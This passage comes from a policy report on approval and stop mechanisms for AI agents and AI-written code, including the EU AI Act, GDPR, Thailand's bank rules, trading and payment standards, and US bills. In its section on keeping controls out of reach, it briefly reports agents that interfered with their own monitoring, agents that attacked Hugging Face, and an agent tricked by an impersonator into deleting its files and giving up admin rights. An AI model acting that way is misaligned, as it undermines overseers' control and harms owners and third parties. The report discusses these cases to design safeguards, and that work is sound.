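Anthropic has since begun work with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others on a scale for judging jailbreaks. The draft scale scores how much ability a jailbreak adds beyond existing tools, how many kinds of attack it helps with, how easily someone could turn it into an attack, and how easily others could find it. An agreed scale would give companies and governments a basis for deciding before the next emergency. For the most severe cases, Anthropic has promised to begin protective measures as soon as it confirms the severity, but it has not specifically promised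 to withdraw the model.

### Keeping the controls out of the agent's reach

Some AI agents have interfered with the monitoring used to supervise them. Any mechanism for stopping an agent must therefore work without the agent's cooperation, and the agent must not be able to change it.

Perez points out that a model by itself only produces output. An ordinary program turns that output into actions, such as sending an e-mail or running a command. People can stop that program by cancelling its credentials, closing its account or cutting its network connection, whatever the model produces. At the bank, a separate service should hold the agent's credentials, and the agent should have no permission to edit that service.

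Older industries have treated a missing signal as a sign of danger. In many industrial plants, a loss of power or signal automatically moves the process toward its safe state. On Victorian railways, small explosives on the track warned drivers to stop, and a driver who received no further signal had to assume danger. An agent's access could likewise expire every few minutes unless an independent monitor renewed it. Disabling the monitor would then end the agent's access instead of freeing it from supervision. An ordinary monitor failure would also interrupt harmless work, so the bank would need a reliable monitor.

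A single stop control may not reach everything an agent has started. The agent may have scheduled tasks, passed instructions to other programs or copied files elsewhere. When OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face in July 2026, Hugging Face could protect its own systems, but it did not know whose agents they were. A company that runs agents should therefore list every account and service the agents can use, and test whether it can cut off the agents' access to all of them at once.

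### When stopping does the harm

An unnecessary stop can also hurt people. The emergency button on an escalator halts it abruptly, which can throw riders off balance. According to Perez, Washington's transit authority once avoided publicising its buttons for fear of pranks, and ordered prominent signs only after a rider's clothing caught in an escalator and strangled them. British railways reduced the danger by letting the driver, who knows the line, choose where to stop. If a passenger pulls the alarm on a modern train between stations, it alerts the driver, who can continue to a platform instead of stopping in a tunnel.

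Agents make a new version of the prank possible. Perez describes an agent that shut itself down, deleted its files and handed over its administrative privileges because a stranger had changed their display name to match the owner's. Anyone may report a danger, but software should verify the identity of anyone who orders it to stop.

Large precautionary stops can cause losses that continue after work resumes. After the Deepwater Horizon oil-rig disaster in 2010, the US government suspended deepwater drilling for six months. A court blocked the order as a "blanket moratorium, with no parameters", and the government then issued a similar one. Rigs left the Gulf of Mexico, and two drilling companies later went bankrupt, though the disaster itself probably caused some of these losses.

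A narrow stop needs less evidence than a full shutdown because it costs less. Suppose an alarm suggests that the bank's new rule is accepting bad transfers, and an engineer needs ten minutes to confirm it. If the alarm is right, about ten bad transfers will go through in that time. At an assumed $1,000 each, they would cost the bank $10,000. Shutting down the whole service for those ten minutes would delay 10,000 transfers, which would cost $5,000 at an assumed 50 cents each. On these figures, a full shutdown is worthwhile only if the alarm is more than 50% likely to be right.

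Switching off only the new rule is much cheaper. If one transfer in a hundred then fails because the balance system is slow, the switch affects 100 customers and costs $50. The engineer should use it whenever the alarm has more than a 0.5% chance of being right. The figures are invented, but their ratio shows the value of building a feature switch before release. The bank could divide authority accordingly, letting the on-call engineer switch off a feature on suspicion alone but requiring stronger evidence or a second person to keep the whole service down.

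Shutting down some services is dangerous, even for a short time. A hospital cannot safely switch off the software in its infusion pumps while patients depend on them unless staff have a manual way to continue treatment and enough practice to use it. Without that alternative, a person with the authority to stop the software may be right to leave it running.

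## What laws and standards require

Some rules for high-stakes software cover the oversight of AI systems while they operate, such as a program that scores loan applicants. Others cover the approval of changes to software, whether a person or an AI wrote them. The bank's transfer change mainly raises the issue of approval because, although a coding agent wrote it, the service that runs it is ordinary code that compares an amount with a balance. A bank could follow every rule on overseeing AI in operation and still release that code without anyone's approval.

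### Whether AI-written software counts as an AI system

The best-known law of the first kind is the European Union's *Artificial Intelligence Act* (2024), which defines an AI system as one that infers from its input how to generate outputs such as predictions or decisions. The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) therefore exclude some software and automated decision-making from the Act. The transfer service applies the same fixed rule to every customer, so it infers nothing. On this reading, ordinary software does not become an AI system merely because an AI wrote it.

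This ordinary reading is stronger than an opposing argument based on the Act's introductory recitals. The recitals exclude systems based on "rules defined solely by natural persons", so someone could argue that the exclusion no longer covers the transfer service once a coding agent, which is not a natural person, has written its rules. But recitals only help to interpret a law, and the definition itself concerns what a system does, not who wrote it. Only the EU's Court of Justice can settle the matter.

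The coding agent is an AI system, but the strictest duties apply only to *high-risk* systems. A system can be high-risk because it is, or is a safety component of, a regulated product that needs an outside safety assessment. It can also be high-risk because its use is listed in Annex III of the Act. Annex III covers areas such as employment, critical infrastructure and access to essential services, but it does not list writing software.

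Whether a system is high-risk depends largely on its *intended purpose*, as its provider describes it. A provider cannot avoid the label by excluding high-risk uses in its terms of service if its marketing promotes them. According to the law firm Arthur Cox, the draft guidelines also cover agents that coordinate linked actions for a high-risk purpose. An agent that only writes code for a benefits office is probably not high-risk, but it probably would be if it also assessed applicants.

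| Software | If it applies fixed rules that an agent wrote | If it uses AI in operation |
|---|---|---|
| The bank's transfer service | Probably not an AI system | An AI system, but approving transfers is not a listed high-risk use |
| A program that decides who receives a disability benefit | Probably not an AI system, though data-protection law may apply | Generally high-risk |
| The code in an infusion pump | Probably not an AI system, though medical-device law applies | High-risk if the AI is a safety component and the pump needs an outside assessment |

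### Oversight and the stop button in the AI Act

Article 14 of the Act requires providers to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively while they are in use. The text on the European Commission's *Article 14* page lists five things that overseers must be able to do, "as appropriate and proportionate":

- understand the system's abilities and limits, and monitor it for anomalies
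- remain aware of the tendency to rely too much on its output
- interpret the output correctly
- decide not to use the system, or "disregard, override or reverse" its output
- intervene, or interrupt the system with a stop button or similar procedure that brings it "to a halt in a safe state"

The first three abilities listed in Article 14 correspond roughly to the knowledge that Sterz and colleagues require of an effective overseer, and the last two to causal power. Article 14 does not cover the overseer's intentions. It also does not require evidence that people can do the job before anyone relies on them, a requirement Ben Green proposed in his criticism of oversight policies.

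The article's closest equivalent to an approval gate is its rule on systems that identify people remotely, for example by their faces. The organisation using such a system may not act on a match until at least two people with the necessary competence, training and authority have separately confirmed it. Either person can block the action by withholding confirmation. The rule does not apply to policing, migration, border control or asylum where the requirement is disproportionate under the law.

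The *deployer*, the organisation that uses the system, has other duties. Article 26 requires it to give overseers the necessary authority and support. If the deployer has reason to think that using the system as instructed may present a risk as defined in the Act, Article 26(5) requires it to suspend use and inform the provider and the authorities. The deployer must also keep any automatic logs it controls for at least six months. These logs can help show what the system did, but they may not show why nobody stopped it.

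The suspension duty belongs to the organisation, so the deployer still has to decide which employee can suspend the system, including at night. Public authorities cannot press the stop button themselves, but Perez explains that they can restrict or recall a system through separate powers over products on the market. When an authority finds that a system breaks the rules, it gives the company up to fifteen working days to correct or withdraw it, whereas Knight Capital's faulty program did its damage in 45 minutes.

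Neither Article 14 nor Article 26(5) applies yet. They were due to take effect for the listed uses in August 2026, but in July the European Union adopted an amending law that postponed them until 2 December 2027 for those uses and 2 August 2028 for regulated products. One reason was the lack of technical standards showing companies how to comply. According to European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025), updated in October 2026, only one such standard, on quality management, had appeared.

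High-risk systems already in use before those dates are generally exempt unless their design later changes significantly, which gives a company with an older system a reason to call its changes insignificant. Public authorities' systems must comply by August 2030 even if their design doesn't change.

### The authority and competence to change a decision

European data-protection law has a more direct test for nominal approval, whether or not a program uses AI. Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation limits decisions that are based solely on automated processing of personal data and have legal or similarly significant effects on a person. An organisation might try to avoid this limit by having an employee approve whatever the computer recommends.

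The EU data-protection authorities' guidelines on automated decision-making (2018) say that human involvement must come from "someone who has the authority and competence to change the decision", and that this person should consider all the relevant data. An employee who isn't allowed to overrule the computer doesn't meet this requirement, and neither does one who is allowed to overrule it but can't judge the case.

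In April 2023, the Amsterdam Court of Appeal ruled on a case about drivers whose accounts Uber had deactivated over suspected fraud. Uber argued that its risk team had made the decisions, and a lower court had accepted this. The appeal court looked at what the team's members had contributed, was not persuaded that their involvement was much more than symbolic, and treated the deactivations as automated decisions.

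In December 2023, the EU's Court of Justice extended the protection of Article 22 of the GDPR to some credit scoring. The case concerned SCHUFA, a German credit agency that calculates the probability that a person will repay a loan. The court held that producing the score can itself be an automated decision if a lender "draws strongly" on it when deciding whether to grant credit. Article 22 can therefore apply to the agency even when the lender makes the final decision.

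The test covers decisions about individuals, so it does not require a bank to have a person approve its code. Approving the code also does not count as human involvement in every decision the code later makes. Suppose an official approves a program that refuses disability benefits under a fixed rule. When the program refuses an applicant a month later, nobody has considered that applicant's case. The refusal is still automated, though the law may allow it on other grounds, such as specific legislation with suitable safeguards.

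### Thailand's rule on strategic functions

On 12 September 2025, Thailand's central bank issued AI guidelines for all financial service providers, according to Tilleke & Gibbins' *Thailand Issues AI Risk Management Guidelines for Financial Service Providers* (2025). According to Kang, the policy requires human participation or oversight when AI is used for strategic functions, including approving credit, new accounts, deposits, withdrawals and transfers. An AI system that approves transfers would therefore need human involvement in Thailand, although the EU's high-risk list does not include this use.

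It is less clear whether the requirement covers ordinary transfer software that an AI wrote. Kang argues that when agents write code for regulated functions, the need for oversight shifts to software development, so he puts such code in the strictest of his three tiers. But the requirement he describes concerns AI used for a function, and a fixed rule that compares two numbers may not count as AI. According to a Mondaq article, the June 2025 draft required human oversight to be part of decision-making when AI served strategic functions, which suggests that a person must be involved in transfer decisions but not necessarily in approving code. The policy also calls for testing and other controls during development, though Kang notes that the regulator has not validated his reading of it.

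"Participation or oversight" also leaves it unclear whether the reviewer has the power to refuse. Someone who watches a dashboard of approved transfers exercises oversight but may be unable to stop one. A bank that wants the requirement to protect customers should specify who can reject a transfer and who can halt the system. Kang's framework, his own proposal for meeting the policy, would also record the reviewer's identity, decision and reasons.

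### Approving a change to trading software

Rules of the second kind are often older and more specific. The EU's Delegated Regulation 2017/589 covers investment firms that use algorithms to trade. Article 5 requires "a person designated by senior management" to authorise the deployment or substantial update of a trading algorithm, whether a person or an AI agent wrote the code. The designated person can therefore block a deployment or substantial update by withholding authorisation.

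The regulation does less to protect the designated person's independence. If that person refuses a release, senior management could presumably appoint someone more agreeable. Firms must separate trading desks from control functions such as risk and compliance, but Article 5 does not specify which side the designated person must come from. A firm could comply with the article's wording by choosing someone who shares the traders' interest in an early launch.

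Article 5 requires the firm to be able to establish when each material change to its trading software was made, what it involved, who made it and who approved it. An investigator can then identify the approver without relying on people's memories. It does not specifically require the firm to record overruled objections, which were missing from the signed page that Thiokol sent to NASA.

Article 12 requires the firm to have a *kill functionality*, the ability to "cancel immediately, as an emergency measure, any or all of its unexecuted orders". Compliance staff must have access to the kill functionality or be in direct contact with someone who does. The firm must also be able to identify which algorithm and which trader, desk or client is responsible for each order. Knight Capital's staff lacked this kind of information in 2012.

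Cancelling orders does not reverse completed trades, and a faulty program may immediately send more orders. Under the regulation, firms should therefore also be able to switch off an algorithm when necessary in stressed markets. The regulation requires real-time alerts within five seconds of the relevant event. At Knight's average rate, positions would have grown by about $12 million in five seconds, six times the account's limit. Automatic limits on orders, which the regulation also requires, have to work before a person can respond.

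### Rules for banks, payment cards and medical devices

The regulation on trading algorithms does not cover ordinary customer transfers, but EU banks must also follow the Digital Operational Resilience Act (unrelated to the software research programme called DORA). The act requires banks to ensure that changes to their systems are "recorded, tested, assessed, approved, implemented and verified in a controlled manner". More detailed rules from 2024 require the functions that approve changes to be independent of those that request and implement them. At the bank in the example, the product manager who asked for fewer failed transfers could not also be the independent approver.

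The drawbacks of outside approval that *Accelerate* reports may apply here too, but the banking rules allow a better arrangement, because a reviewer can be independent of the people who requested a change and still know the system. For example, a payments specialist from another team could know about out-of-date balances without having a stake in the launch.

Companies that handle payment cards follow the Payment Card Industry Data Security Standard, which the card companies enforce through contracts. Version 4.0.1 (2024) requires a manual or automated review of custom software before release to find and correct security weaknesses. If the review is manual, changes must be "reviewed by individuals other than the originating code author" who know about secure coding, and management must approve them before release.

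The rule that code must be reviewed by someone other than its author is harder to apply when an AI agent writes the code. The engineer who gave the agent the task could claim to be an independent reviewer, unless the company counts that engineer as an author too. The rule doesn't apply to a company that uses only automated code review, but the company still needs documented approval from authorised parties for changes to live systems. The approver could meet that requirement without reading the code. Because the standard is about security, a secure program that relies on an out-of-date balance might also pass the code review.

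The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) can refuse some changes to medical devices. Since February 2026, US manufacturers have had to follow quality rules based on the international standard ISO 13485, which requires them to review and approve design changes before implementing them, and to keep records of the changes and reviews. For many devices, a change that "could significantly affect the safety or effectiveness of the device" also needs a new submission to the FDA. The manufacturer first decides whether a change is that significant, so the FDA's power to refuse it depends partly on the manufacturer's decision.

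Since December 2022, US law has also let the FDA authorise some changes in advance through a *predetermined change control plan*. The FDA's 2024 guidance on AI-enabled devices recommends that the plan describe the intended changes, explain how they will be developed and tested, and assess their benefits and risks. For example, a manufacturer might ask permission to retrain an infusion pump's alarm on new data, provided the alarm still detects at least 99% of blockages in a specified test. The FDA can refuse the plan. If the FDA accepts it, the manufacturer can make changes that follow the plan without a new submission, though the manufacturer's own approval process still applies.

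A regulator can approve a plan for future software changes in advance, but this works only if the plan sets the right test. For example, an alarm that detects 99% of blockages could still be dangerous if false alarms made nurses ignore it. A change outside the plan may need another submission, which gives the regulator another chance to refuse it.

| Rule | Who approves | Whether that person or body can refuse | What proof is kept |
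|---|---|---|---|
| EU algorithmic trading | A person designated by senior management | Yes, by withholding authorisation | The time and nature of each material change, who made it and who approved it |
| EU bank systems | A function independent of those requesting and implementing the change | Yes, since changes need approval | Records of changes under the bank's change procedure |
| Payment cards, manual code review | A reviewer other than the author, then management | Management can withhold approval, and the company must correct weaknesses before release | Evidence of the review, correction and approval |
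| Payment cards, automated code review | Authorised parties approve the change but need not read the code | Yes, by withholding approval of the change | The reason for the change, its security impact, testing and approval |
| US medical devices | The manufacturer, and the FDA for many significant changes | Yes, both can refuse | Design-change records and any submission to the FDA |
| US medical devices with an advance plan | The FDA approves the plan and the manufacturer approves each change | The FDA can refuse the plan, and the manufacturer can refuse a change | The plan, test results and design-change records |

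These rules do more to give approvers authority than to ensure they understand what they approve. The payment-card standard requires manual reviewers to understand secure coding, and the trading regulation requires firms to have staff with enough technical knowledge. But none of the provisions described here limits how many changes one person may approve in a day or requires firms to test whether approvers find planted faults. A company could therefore have complete approval records even if the approver was too tired to notice faults.

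### Seven binding stop requirements in forty instruments

Rules on stopping AI are less common. Perez examined forty laws, standards, international agreements and company frameworks whose main purpose is to govern AI, and found that only seven contain a binding requirement about stopping it. Perez counted powers for public authorities to order a stop, duties for private parties to carry out a stop, and requirements to build the ability to stop into a system.

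| Instrument | What it provides |
|---|---|
| EU AI Act | A built-in stop and a deployer's duty to suspend use of high-risk systems, with separate public powers over their availability |
| Vietnam's Law on Artificial Intelligence | Developers and providers must fix, suspend or recall a system after a serious incident, and agencies can order suspension or recall |
| South Korea's Framework Act on Intelligent Informatization | The head of any central agency can require an emergency shutdown to prevent imminent harm to life or body |
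| South Korea's Framework Act on AI | A minister can order a company to cease a violation, which may mean stopping a service |
| China's 2023 measures on generative AI | Providers must stop generating illegal content they discover, and regulators can suspend a service in serious cases |
| China's 2026 measures on human-like AI | A provider must limit or stop a service after finding a major security threat, and regulators can order a stop |
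| California's AI Transparency Act | A provider must revoke a licence within 96 hours of learning that the licensee has disabled a required disclosure that content is AI-generated |

Only the EU law, the Vietnamese law and the older Korean law provide a way to stop an AI system in operation. The other laws mostly restrict a service or its use. When a Californian provider revokes one company's licence, for example, the system can keep running for every other customer. Perez considers Vietnam's division of responsibilities the most complete among the national laws. The Korean shutdown power is broad, but it is spread across the whole central government, with no organisation dedicated to using it.

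Perez also identifies six places where someone could interrupt an AI agent:

- the model, which generates the instructions
- the connections to tools and other services
- the server running the agent's program
- the servers running the model
- the processors beneath them
- the power supply

Different companies may control different parts of an AI system, and stopping one part can leave the others running. If the model's provider cuts off a bank's agent, the agent's program may still carry out instructions it has already received. No law in the survey coordinates a stop across several parts, and none fully specifies what to preserve or when to restart.

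The survey's count of seven rules that require a way to stop software is partial, because it excludes laws about existing activities that now use AI, such as driving. For the same reason, it leaves out the trading regulation's requirement for kill functionality, which applies to an algorithm whether or not it uses AI. A bank that looks only at laws with "AI" in their titles could therefore miss its most specific duties.

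The United States has several federal and state measures on AI, but Perez finds that none gives a public authority a dedicated power to stop a running AI system. An executive order of June 2026 sets up voluntary government access to some models before release and specifically avoids requiring licences. California's and New York's laws on frontier AI, meaning the most capable models, require developers to report serious safety incidents, but neither law authorises officials to interrupt a model during one.

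### US bills that would let the government block a release

Three proposals in Congress on the most advanced AI models would create a regulator in the Commerce Department and let the government block dangerous models, but their other requirements differ. None had become law as of 4 December 2026, according to Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (2026).

| Proposal | How the government could block a release | Status |
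|---|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act, from Representative Lori Trahan | It could block a dangerous model, but the bill sets no binding federal safety standards | Proposed, not law |
| MONITOR Act, from Senator Adam Schiff | A developer would need approval before releasing an advanced model | Proposed, not law |
| SAFE AI Act | It could block a dangerous model, with government evaluators working inside AI companies | Discussion draft, not law |

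The MONITOR Act puts the burden most clearly on the developer, because a release could not go ahead until the government approved it. If the government could block dangerous models but releases did not generally need approval, officials would have to find the danger and act in time. If they said nothing, the release would go ahead, as the Challenger launch did.

Such powers attract objections from opposite sides. David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, dismissed a related plan from Anthropic's chief executive as "regulatory capture", meaning regulation that serves the companies it is supposed to control, Axios reported in *AI leaders beg* (2026). A costly approval process could favour large developers, which can afford it more easily than new competitors. On the other side, the FRONTIER Act's lack of binding standards could make a refusal harder to justify, and most of the SAFE AI Act's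 measures would take 18 months to start.

Another bill, the AI Kill Switch Act, covers models already in use. Introduced in the House of Representatives in July 2026, it would require large developers to maintain the ability to shut their models down, and would let the secretary of homeland security order a shutdown after a defined incident. Perez calls it the first US proposal to give a public authority power over an AI system in operation. Any of these bills that Congress does not pass before its current term ends in early January 2027 will lapse and have to be reintroduced.

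California came closer to a shutdown law in 2024, when its legislature passed SB 1047. The bill would have required developers of very large models to be able to shut them down fully. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it, objecting that it singled out the largest and most expensive models without considering whether a system was used in a high-risk setting. The same objection applies to using the new federal proposals to protect bank customers. The proposals could keep a dangerous model off the market but would not require anyone to approve the forty lines of code that a permitted model wrote for the transfer service.
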